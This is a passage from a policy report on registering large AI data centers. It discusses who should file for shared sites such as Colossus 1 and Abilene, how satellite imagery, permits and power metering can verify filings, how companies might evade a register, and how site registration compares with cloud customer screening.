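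The power-level rule has the same gaps and also causes some double filing, because "operating a site" is vaguer than overseeing all of it. At Abilene, Oracle operates hundreds of megawatts of servers and Crusoe operates the buildings around them. The EU avoids some of this by defining types of operator and leaving out colocation customers, whereas a bill that refers only to operators might require both companies to file. Two filings would do little harm if each gave the site's address and one total, but an official who took them for separate sites would count the same power twice.

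Officials could at least infer from the EU's operator types that a campus has an outside user. Under those rules, SpaceXAI would have registered Colossus 1 as an enterprise operator, then as a co-hosting operator after Anthropic arrived. Officials would see that change in the filing due in May 2027, a year after the deal, but would not learn the customer's name.

A power-level rule also has to specify which power plants belong to a site. xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there. A Tennessee register that counted only the grid connection and generators in the state could make the site appear much smaller than it is.

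The approval rule is best at identifying users, because officials can ask about customers before they approve the chips. The company that receives the chips would need the approval, so at Abilene Oracle would have to apply and Crusoe would not. But an approval describes the site only as it was on the day officials granted it. A review of Colossus 1 in 2024 would have recorded xAI as the only user, and that record would now be wrong unless the approval required SpaceXAI to report new customers.

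This rule also requires officials to have something to withhold, which American officials lack when American companies install chips at home.

### What it means to possess a cluster

Whether Anthropic would have to report Colossus 1 under the cluster rule depends on the meaning of "possession", which the proposed rule does not define. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic has exclusive use of the site, possibly for three years.

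"Possession" probably means something other than ownership. Someone who buys a cluster is already "acquiring" it, so "coming into possession" would add little if it meant becoming the owner. A separate part of the rule covers the "ownership and possession" of model weights, which suggests that the drafters saw these as different things. If possession did mean ownership, Anthropic clearly would not have to report.

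"Possession" more naturally means physical custody. A company possesses a cluster if it holds the machines, decides who may touch them and could move or disconnect them. This reading gives "coming into possession" a purpose, because it covers a company that leases rather than buys hardware and installs it in its own building.

Under the custody reading, Valor might have to report acquiring the GPUs it leases to CTC, even though it may have no staff near them. CTC kept the machines throughout the sale and leaseback, so it would have to report them only because it had acquired them earlier. A rule based on who held the chips on a given date would avoid this difficulty.

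The strongest argument that Anthropic possesses Colossus 1 is that it controls everything the machines do. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would "use all of the compute capacity" there. No other customer shares the site. If a government wants to know who could train a dangerous model, the company that can use every chip for years matters more than the company that replaces broken ones.

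The contract terms suggest the opposite. SpaceX's registration statement for its share offering, quoted in Willison (2026), describes "Cloud Services Agreements" that give Anthropic "access to compute capacity" at both Colossus sites through May 2029. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic disclosed in a November filing that neither side may cancel during initial periods ending in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Musk has said that SpaceX may reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but he did not say who would decide that.

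Shipping law similarly gives possession to a company that charters a ship without a crew, but not to one that charters a ship with the owner's crew, even if it chooses the voyages for years. Colossus 1 resembles the ship with a crew, since SpaceXAI keeps the hardware running and Anthropic directs the work. A longer contract, or one that neither side could cancel, would not change who possesses the machines.

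So on the better reading, Anthropic does not possess Colossus 1 and would not have to report it as a cluster. The rule's separate reporting requirement for training runs above 10^26 operations probably would not apply to the site either, because Anthropic said it would use the capacity to serve subscribers. SpaceXAI would not have to report the change of user, because it had not acquired or developed anything new. The government would have the site on record as xAI's, with no notice that another AI company had taken it over.

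Officials could instead interpret possession as exclusive use. This would cover Anthropic at Colossus 1 and OpenAI at Abilene, but officials would also need to decide how to treat smaller or shorter deals. Google can use about 110,000 GPUs at a site it shares with others, and it is unclear whether SpaceXAI reserves particular machines for it. A company that rented 60,000 H100s for a weekend would have exclusive use of a cluster above the 8-bit threshold. Each of these customers would file alongside the chip owner, again giving officials two reports for one set of chips.

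The custody reading is also harder to apply to colocation. The landlord guards the doors and controls the power, while the tenant owns the servers and has the passwords. The tenant has the better claim to possession, because the landlord isn't normally allowed to use or move the servers without the tenant's permission, but a cautious landlord might file anyway.

A drafter can avoid this dispute by dropping the word and asking separately who runs the site, who owns the chips, who holds them, and who has the right to use them.

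### A clause with one filer per site

The following wording would make one company responsible for each site and oblige the others to supply what only they know:

1. The facility operator must file for the site. If several companies share that role, they must choose one of them and inform the regulator. Until they do, the landowner must file.
2. The filing must name the owner of the accelerators and any company that leases them from the owner.
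3. The filing must name every tenant with the right to use at least 10 percent of the site's computing speed, or 10^20 operations per second, whichever is less. Speed means 8-bit operations without sparsity. A tenant is any company that has this right for 30 days or more, counting renewals, under a property lease, a colocation agreement, a cloud agreement or any other contract.
4. Each chip owner and tenant named in the filing must name its own customers above the same limit. It may send their names directly to the regulator.
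5. The filer must report a change in any of these names within 14 days after the companies sign the contract, and before the new tenant starts work.
6. The filer is liable for filing on time and for the facts it knows. Every other company is liable for the facts it supplies or withholds.

At Abilene, Crusoe would file and name Oracle, and Oracle would have to name OpenAI. Amazon would file for New Carlisle and name Anthropic. SB Energy would file for Milam County because it runs a site in Texas, no matter which SoftBank company owned the chips. TeraWulf and Fluidstack would have to settle who files for Lake Mariner, and the filing would list AI XPV Platform, Fluidstack and the company that uses the chips.

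The chip owner could reasonably file instead, since it has the purchase records and usually the network plans. But a chip owner may be partly a financing firm, as at Colossus 2, and a colocation building may have dozens of chip owners, none of whom can report the building's total power. The compute user would be a worse choice because it changes most often. A facility operator can be wrong about the chips, so the clause makes other companies liable for their own answers.

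The landowner is a useful fallback because every site has one and its name is in the property records. If Lancium faced the penalty until Crusoe and Oracle agreed on a filer, it would have a strong reason to make them agree.

The definition of "tenant" needs to go beyond property leases. Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2* records that Anthropic leased data center space there in May 2026, while SpaceX describes the deal as a cloud service. If the law counted only leases of space, SpaceXAI could truthfully file that it had no tenants.

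The size of the site determines which of the two limits in the third point is lower. Epoch AI's late-November estimate for Colossus 2 is about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, so a company could do a great deal of work there without reaching the 10 percent limit of 147,500. The limit of 10^20 operations per second is lower, at about 50,500 H100s, or 3.4 percent of the site. At a site of 60,000 H100-equivalents, the 10 percent limit would be lower and would cover any tenant with 6,000 or more.

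A tenant's right to file directly with the regulator matters because many tenants do not want their landlord to know their business. A colocation tenant, for example, could have an unannounced customer that its landlord might also compete for. Oracle might not object to naming OpenAI, whose role is public. The law would have to override confidentiality agreements like those that most Malaysian operators have signed.

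### What the clause would still miss

Subleasing is the most obvious remaining gap. The fourth point covers a long chain such as the one at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack leases the buildings and another company uses the chips, but it fails if a tenant divides its share into small enough parts. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 H100-equivalents at a site of 500,000 and rents them to three customers, about 33,000 each. Each customer is below both limits, so the register would show the cloud company but not its customers. Officials would need to see the cloud company's own records to learn the customers' names.

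A company can also stay below the limits by renting at many sites. At ten sites of 500,000 H100-equivalents each, it could rent 49,000 at every site, or 490,000 in all, without appearing in the register. It might do this for ordinary reasons, such as serving users in different regions. Lawmakers could require each compute user to report its total rentals, but that would put a duty on customers, and the site register alone could not verify the totals.

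Some contracts do not fix how much capacity a tenant gets at each site. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX cover capacity "across" Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, so its share at each may vary. The filer should report the most that a tenant could use at each site, even though the total for all sites would then exceed what the tenant has paid for. If a cloud company places customers' work wherever chips are free, no customer has a right to a share of any one site, and the filing would list only the cloud company.

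Tenants can change between an operator's annual updates to the register. Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal on May 6, 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that it was using the site by June 1. With a 14-day deadline, the regulator would have received Anthropic's name by about May 20 if the companies signed on the day of the announcement. Rentals shorter than 30 days would not appear. Extending the duty to them would add many small changes to the register for little gain, since short rentals are less suited to training a leading model.

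Plans for tenants also change before any chips arrive. OpenAI had planned to expand to 2.1 GW at Abilene, but by April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft joined Crusoe in developing the adjacent 900 MW site. If operators file at the start of construction, the register should mark each tenant as planned until it takes over its space, so that officials do not count a company's capacity at both the old and new locations.

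The clause identifies who has the use of the chips but not what they do with them, so it misses some important changes. SpaceXAI already owned both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 when it moved its training from the first to the second, so a list of tenants would not have shown which site was training Grok, its AI model. Anthropic could likewise switch Colossus 1 from serving subscribers to training without changing the entry.

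Finally, the names in a filing are reliable only if the companies answer accurately. The filing should also give each company's ultimate parent, because some corporate connections are less familiar than SpaceX's takeover of xAI. A tenant hiding behind a shell company would satisfy the wording of the clause until someone checked who controlled the shell.

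## Checking the register, and the ways around it

A regulator can check where a site is, how much power it has and roughly how fast its computers are without the operator's help. Epoch AI already does this for companies that have never filed anything, and a register's staff could copy its method. Outsiders have much more trouble confirming who owns the chips and who uses them.

### From satellite pictures to a chip count

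Most searches for data centers begin with a written lead. Epoch AI follows company announcements, news reports, social media and other organizations' databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through pictures of the county, saw a large patch of newly cleared land, and recognized buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. A regulator could have better leads, because a law could require utilities and permit offices to report large projects to it.

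From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, are too coarse to show this equipment, but they show when builders clear land and put up roofs. To count fans, an analyst needs pixels of about 30 centimeters or less.

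The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a formula that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The analyst then calculates:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

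The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. In a picture of Google's Omaha campus, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and the formula gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute there, which converts to about 211.7 MW. This close match confirms only the size of the cooling equipment. Epoch AI puts each Omaha building at about 79 MW of IT power, so the towers probably have spare capacity or serve more than one building.

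The next step is to convert power into a number of chips. Each H100 in an eight-chip server accounts for 1.275 kW. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, which brings the total to about 1.45 kW per chip. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore hold about 69,000 H100s.

Outsiders seldom know which chips a building holds. When Epoch AI infers the chip model from the owner's purchases, it assumes that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. For a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025, for instance, it assumes Nvidia's B200. Inferring the chip model is the weakest step, as the large correction to the estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site showed.

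Permits provide information that pictures can't. Besides the generators' capacity, an application for an American air-quality permit often gives the address, the facility's owner, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. A permit records what a company intended to build, so Epoch AI compares it with later pictures of the site. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on power, including company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

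### How far to trust the estimates

Equipment specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the formula predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases where it learned the true capacity, its estimate was nearly exact, and in others its predictions were 77 to 118 percent of a reference value. But its researchers had adjusted the formula using the same reference data, so it may do worse on new sites. They think their estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

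Pictures can therefore expose a large lie in a filing but not a small one. If the outside estimate is 100 MW, a filing of 85 MW would not stand out, but a filing of 40 MW would be a good reason to visit the site.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's researchers once calculated 1.5 GW for a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of its Trainium accelerators, but the formula does not work on them because they have no obvious fans outside.

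Predictions are less reliable than estimates of what has already been built. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus campus to pass 1 GW of facility power in May 2026 and Abilene to pass it in July. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power, or about 810 MW with overhead, and Abilene seems to have passed 1 GW only when its last buildings opened around November. The 2025 forecast for Colossus 2, of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, was close to the later estimate of 1.475 million.

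Companies' own announcements can be unreliable too. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite pictures of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its builder, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But a picture from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The planned opening also moved from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase. If a developer had to register at the start of construction, officials could check its progress reports against a few pictures. The pictures cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one round for 50 campuses of 5 square kilometers each would cost $3,750 at $15 per square kilometer and $75,000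 at $300.

Epoch AI's directory launched on November 4, 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, that held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of the world's AI computing. By September 16, 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent, and by late November it had 99 sites. A research group with no legal powers did this in a year, which suggests that a regulator could assemble an independent list of the largest sites before the first filings arrive.

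The directory's gaps are mostly in who owns and uses the chips. In a version with 96 sites, Epoch AI gives an IT power figure for every site but names a chip owner for only 86, and marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. Users are even harder to identify, because AI companies often keep secret which sites they rent. A register would therefore add the most in the fields that officials cannot check from pictures, and they would have to verify those from documents.

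### What other evidence adds, and where it stops working

Satellite detection depends on size. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how the visible equipment changes as a site shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Very, on a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same |
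| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Similar to units on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

Satellite detection becomes unreliable somewhere below 10 MW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Joshua Clymer's software for recognizing data centers in satellite pictures found every site above that size but missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They caution that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but still only of the outside, and they need permission to fly.

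Like a megawatt trigger, this is a limit on power, so the computing capacity it allows rises as hardware becomes more efficient. If Epoch AI's projection for the last Omaha building is right, a site in 2028 could reach 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits with about 10 MW of IT power.

Electricity records have a similar limit. An AI site's steady load stands out because most commercial buildings use much less at night, and few enough customers have such a load at 10 MW for an official to check each one. At 0.1 MW, the site is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. The records are more helpful for checking a site that has already filed. Since AI data centers normally average no more than 80 percent of their capacity, a site that declares 40 MW of facility power and averages 38 MW probably has more capacity than it declared. This check also requires the utility's cooperation.

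Chip sellers' invoices list models and quantities, which pictures can't show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data centers also need many other specialized components, so suppliers' documents could reveal a site that nobody declared. Contractors sometimes publicize their work, too. Epoch AI learned about Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana partly from a construction company.

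Inspectors can confirm the chip model and count by visiting the site. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed, which needs no new technology. If 5 percent of the racks hold a different chip from the one in the filing, an inspector who opens 60 racks at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

An operator who wants to seem smaller would leave racks out of the filing, and a sample drawn from the filing would miss them, so inspectors would need to see every room. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, compares facilities with their plans during construction so that nobody can add hidden rooms or piping, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. Satellite pictures taken before the roof goes on might also show where the rows of racks will be,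 according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Baker and colleagues class inspections, supplier records, cameras, design checks and satellite pictures as supplementary, because they think each covers too little or a determined state could get around it. They place more weight on security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips' networks and power supplies, and people who might talk. However, they are judging whether each method works against a government trying to hide the use of thousands of chips for months. A national register mostly deals with companies, which have lenders, auditors and employees, and Scher and Thiergart expect domestic developers to be less capable of cheating and more law-abiding. The simpler checks should therefore work better for a national register.

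### Measuring what a site is doing

An on-site power meter might show when a site switches from serving users to training a model, which a list of tenants does not show. In training, the chips repeat a cycle of computing together and then exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When the chips serve many users, their power use fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

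The rhythm drifts in real training runs because machines slow down or overheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested software that follows the drift, an idea borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. With five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, and it falsely flagged 1 percent of sites that were only serving users. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than a utility needs for billing, but it can sit on the building's power supply, outside the operator's control.

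A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is too high for continuous use, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and an innocent site would set off about three alarms daily. Combining a full day's readings cuts the rate to 0.1 percent. At that setting, the software caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the best of eight hiding methods. In small-scale tests, an operator who used that method needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model equally well.

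All the power data were simulated, and training could be harder to detect at a real campus with batteries, cooling equipment and several tenants. The software detects the rhythm of power use, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off. A regulator could use an alarm as a reason to question the operator, but hardly as proof of training. In another experiment that Kimpson and colleagues cite, sensors on the chips identified training 98.2 percent of the time, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time when the operator disguised the hardest cases.

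### Seven routes around a register

The gaps in a register differ mainly in whether they are lawful and what they cost the company that uses them.

| Route | Lawful? | Cost to the company | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying below the trigger | Yes | Low for a small developer, high for a leading one | Chip invoices and a short declaration |
| Dividing a training job among sites | Yes, unless the law adds linked sites together | Extra network equipment and some lost efficiency | Each user's total across all sites |
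| Using a shell company or leaving out a tenant | Only if the form does not ask | Almost nothing | Payment records and parent companies' names |
| Describing the site as ordinary computing | No | Almost nothing until someone visits | A site visit |
| Generating power on site | Yes, with permits | High, but companies do it for other reasons | Air permits and pictures |
| Building abroad | Yes | High | Reports from the parent company, satellites |
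| Not filing | No | The penalty, if caught | Permits, utility lists and pictures |

### Staying small and dividing the work

A company that builds a 49 MW site under a 50 MW registration threshold breaks no rule, and it may need a site of that size. But officials cannot tell 49 MW from 55 MW by counting fans. Because their estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, any estimate between about 36 and 70 MW leaves open whether the site should have registered. Owners of sites in this range could sign a one-page declaration of their chips, which officials could compare with the sellers' invoices.

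Staying below the trigger is expensive for a company that needs a lot of computing. To keep one million H100-equivalents off a register with a trigger of 50,500, it would need at least 20 separate sites, each with its own land, substation and staff. A developer that needs 100,000 would need only two. Splitting sites is therefore much more attractive to second-rank developers than to the leaders, whose campuses are already far above the trigger.

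Small sites are a bigger problem if a company can use several of them for one training run. Google had already done this with large sites by 2024. Scher and Thiergart quote Google's Gemini paper, which describes combining groups of chips in several data centers to train the largest model, using the ordinary method of keeping all the chips synchronized. Meta trained its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in one or two data centers.

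Newer methods exchange results less often, so they can work over slower connections between sites. In 2024, the evidence for these methods came mainly from small-scale research. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 of the "growing success" of training spread over many smaller clusters, which they see as a challenge to site inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten listed it in 2026 among the trends that make computing thresholds harder to maintain. Neither source measures how much splitting a run adds to the cost of training a leading model. Scher and Thiergart consider a run split among 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each that costs 30 percent more than a run at one site, which a state could easily afford. The 30 percent is an illustration, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as a known cost.

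Splitting work among large sites leaves a different gap, because the register would list every site but wouldn't show which ones work together. If a company put 25,000 of Nvidia's B300s at each of four sites, each site would have about 62,500 H100-equivalents and would have to register at the 8-bit threshold. The regulator could use the filing form to ask about fast connections to other sites, and could add up the computing power each user has across the country.

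That total would be incomplete if a user's share at some sites was too small to report. The most reliable remedy is to track chips from the factory. For an international agreement, Scher and Thiergart recommend this over relying on detecting data centers, because fewer than 20 fabrication plants make AI chips and each chip would be counted wherever it goes. They think focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies try less hard to deceive.

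### Missing names and misleading descriptions

If the registration form asks only for a data center's operator, the operator can legally leave out its tenants at no expense. This would probably be the most important gap in practice, because it would hide much of the computing that Anthropic and OpenAI use. If the form also asked for large tenants and their parent companies, leaving them out would make the filing false.

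Officials would still have to find the false filings. A shell company can sign a lease, but someone has to lend or supply the money for the site. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a 100 MW site would cost about $3.8 billion, mostly for servers and network equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing whether an organization's cash flows add up, and they note that forging accounts is riskier when employees can report it to the authorities.

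The building itself may reveal its owner, as Amazon's did in Mississippi, and permits and local tax agreements sometimes name a company missing from the filing. Nothing visible identifies a tenant who rents computing over the network, so the regulator would depend on the cloud company's records for those tenants. A site register therefore also needs some customer screening.

An operator could also name everyone correctly but falsely describe the site as ordinary computing. If every large data center had to answer a short question about accelerators, some operators might be tempted to answer "none" falsely to avoid the full filing. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that non-AI work used more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity, so officials would have to find the false answers among many honest ones.

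Officials could question sites with far more cooling equipment than their floor area suggests. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide the difference fairly easily. A company would find it harder, since its supplier has invoices for the chips and an inspector could see the chips within minutes. However, inspectors may not get into a government data center that handles classified work.

A site may switch to AI later, as Prometheus did, and its operator may not think to update the old entry, so the regulator should ask the operator of every large data center again each year.

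### Power plants on site and campuses abroad

Companies that generate their own electricity mostly do so because the grid can't connect them soon enough, but on-site generation leaves a gap in any register that uses grid records to check power. SpaceXAI's first Memphis campus shows how large the gap can be and how easily others can see it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, and by April 2025 pictures from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began dismantling the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines by July, and a satellite picture from October showed 12.

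Running a data center on its own turbines does little to hide it, because turbines are large and need exhaust stacks and, in the United States, an air permit. In Epoch AI's experience, even sites that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually.

A register that covers only domestic sites leaves out campuses in other countries. Few companies would probably put a multibillion-dollar campus abroad only to avoid filing, since factors such as the price of power and access to chips matter more, but the missing sites are still a problem. A government can require its own companies to report what they own or rent abroad, as the American cluster proposal would have done for foreign branches, but it cannot require the same of foreign companies.

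Satellites can observe data centers abroad without permission, but analysts lose some of their other evidence there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its sources include company disclosures but no regulatory filings, which Epoch had for Omaha, and it names no user. The estimate also depends heavily on the chip model. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt because it uses Huawei's chips, while Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200. An analyst who assumed Horinger had the same mix of chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

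Equipment also looks different from country to country. Substations in China are often indoors, as are some in the United Arab Emirates because of the heat.

### Not filing at all

The first round of European filings showed that, before the deadline, officials need a list of who should file. For large sites, permits, utility connections and Epoch AI's directory would provide most of it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss obscure sites, and that many such sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing.

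*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would use satellite and power monitoring to look for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that these methods find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. If someone is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

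Hiding a site costs money and requires more people to keep quiet. Someone who built a data center underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before, as Baker and colleagues point out, and its employees could talk. AI projects already involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Neither number is likely to include the crews who build and maintain the data centers. A reward for reporting an unregistered site would cost little, though it may work less well if AI systems replace many of the engineers.

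Officials can also use chip sales to find sites missing from the register. About 4.5 million of the AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide have no identified owner, including 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace most of these and leave around a million, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A regulator with sales records could make a similar comparison for each company. If a company has bought 500,000 accelerators and its registered sites hold 420,000, it should be able to explain where the other 80,000 are. They may be in small sites, in storage or with a new owner, and if the company can't show which, officials would know to inspect it.

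## Site registration against customer screening: what each reveals and costs

Three cases show how differently the two designs work. A well-known AI company trains models on its own chips at its own campus. An unfamiliar firm rents 20,000 H100s from a large cloud company. A reseller buys capacity from an American cloud company and sells it to a customer in another country.

The table assumes a register that names any tenant with at least 10 percent of a site's computing speed or 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, whichever is less. For screening, it assumes the rules in the January 2024 US cloud proposal.

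| Case | What a site register shows, and when | What customer screening shows, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI company, own campus | Address, operator and planned power at the start of construction, then the chips in each building as it opens | Nothing |
| Unfamiliar firm renting 20,000 H100s | The cloud company and the site's total chips, but the firm's name only if the site has 200,000 H100-equivalents or fewer | The firm's name, payment details and IP addresses, which the cloud company holds from the day the account opens |
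| Reseller with a foreign customer | The reseller if its share is large enough, and the customer if its share is too | The customer's details, which the reseller holds, and a report to the government if the reseller learns of a dangerous training run |

### What officials would learn in each case

Registration is most useful when the company is known. If Google's schedule at Omaha was typical, officials would have heard about the campus in late 2022 or early 2023, a year or more before the first building began operating, while customer screening would have given them no information.

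The unfamiliar firm is much harder for a register to catch. A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that the provider runs as a single service. The largest sites have far more than 200,000 H100-equivalents. At a site with 500,000, the firm's share would be 4 percent, and it might not have a fixed share there at all.

Yet 20,000 H100s are enough for a very large training run. The American proposal of September 2024 set the threshold for reporting a training run at 10^26 operations. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform that many in about 59 days, and at a third of that speed they would need about six months. If the firm rented B300s instead, it could finish in about ten weeks, and its 50,000 H100-equivalents would still be slightly below the register's limit of 10^20 operations per second.

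Screening reveals more about customers than site registration does, but cloud companies would have to verify only foreign customers' details, and officials would need a reason to ask for them. So for most customers, screening would help investigators trace someone after an incident but give little warning before one.

Reports about a reseller's customers would pass through an additional company. If a foreign reseller learned that a foreign customer was training a model that could help with cyberattacks, it would tell the American provider, which would report the training to the Commerce Department. Both companies earn money from the customer. The report would include the identifying details that providers collect from every customer, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024).

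The Department could also act against the reseller or its whole country. If many people in that country used American cloud services for attacks, the Department could restrict their access, starting 30 days after it published its reasons. It would first have to consider how much the restriction would hurt American providers.

If the reseller's customer had a Chinese parent, officials would probably get the earliest warning from the export rule of November 2026. The customer's 20,000 H100s would be 26 times the rule's threshold, and a chip supplier that knew this would need a license before shipping anything.

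### The case for watching customers

Sastry and colleagues argue that the location and ownership of AI chips "can only tell a regulator so much" about what people do with them. Most of the data centers outside China that can train large models belong to a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent them out. Officials who knew every building and its owner would still not know who was developing AI there. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check their customers and report heavy use. They present this as a complement to knowing how many chips exist and who owns them, so they are not objecting to a register.

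They also point out that when something goes wrong, a cloud company can quickly shut down the harmful AI system and help identify who launched it, much as a web host can take down a site that sells illegal drugs. With only a site register, officials would have the name of a facility operator. If that operator is a landlord, it may be able to do little except cut the power.

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to protect their customers' models from theft, keep records of computing use, verify what customers do and refuse service to those who break the rules. Airlines and banks already check customers' identities and turn some away. Because one cloud company serves many AI companies, a regulator would deal with few firms, and those firms already sort their customers by how much computing they buy.

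The largest advantage of screening over registration is that it lets cloud companies refuse service. If a law required AI developers to have licenses, a cloud company could cut off a single unlicensed customer without interrupting anyone else's work.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud company cannot confirm what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. They also think the scheme depends on several governments adopting it, because customers could move to countries with looser rules.

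One objection to both papers is that customer screening does little about an AI company that owns its computing hardware, since the company would be screening itself. A register would at least show that the hardware exists, but not how the company uses it.

This gap could widen. Anthropic gets its computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so today it always has a provider. But its share prospectus describes a plan, Anthropic Direct, under which partners would supply the property and power and run the data centers day to day while Anthropic leased the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic обязалась потратить до $567 млрд на вычислительные мощности* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune. Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it. It began signing the contracts around September 30, 2026, and payments on the five-year leases total $125.2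 billion.

If those leases give Anthropic control of the machines, the 2024 definition of a cloud service would probably not cover them, so customer screening would miss one of the world's largest users of computing. A register of everyone who leases accelerators from their owner would still include Anthropic.

### What registration costs

The cluster proposal of September 2024 is the best guide to the paperwork for site registration. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in the Federal Register that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on it. If 15 companies filed, the most the Bureau expected, each would spend about 333 hours. At $157 an hour, the Commerce Department's figure for a lawyer's time in its cloud proposal, that is about $52,000 a year per company and $785,000 in all. By comparison, a single 100 MW AI site costs about $3.8 billion.

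A register covering only sites should take companies less time than this, since the Bureau's listed questions were all about models. The companies' other costs matter more than the time.

In its comments on the EU's data center register, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, said that colocation companies do not have their tenants' server data. To get it, they have to ask tenants for confidential information, even though the colocation company may be a competitor and the tenants have duties of confidence to their own customers. Existing contracts often make this harder. The association wanted colocation companies to report only what they control at first, with tenants' data to follow by 2026.

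By December 2025, DIGITALEUROPE had proposed that the European Commission run a secure platform on which landlord and tenant would each enter their own figures under a shared reference number, without seeing the other's (DIGITALEUROPE (2025)). An AI register could work the same way, which would be better than making the landlord collect everything.

Two of the association's other requests would work badly for an AI register. It wanted the duty to start 12 months after a data center opens, by which time an AI campus may have doubled in size. It also wanted the authorities to erase each site's figures within two years, which would prevent them from checking a company's chip purchases against its sites over several years.

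The risk to trade secrets is a more serious objection. DIGITALEUROPE argued that competitors could work out from the number of racks what hardware a cloud company uses and what services it runs, and that the risk grows when someone can see all the figures together. It later argued that a site's total energy use similarly indicates its computing capacity and customer base. An energy register could perhaps do without some of these figures, but an AI register exists to collect them, so it needs strict confidentiality rules, like those that would have protected the answers under the cluster proposal.

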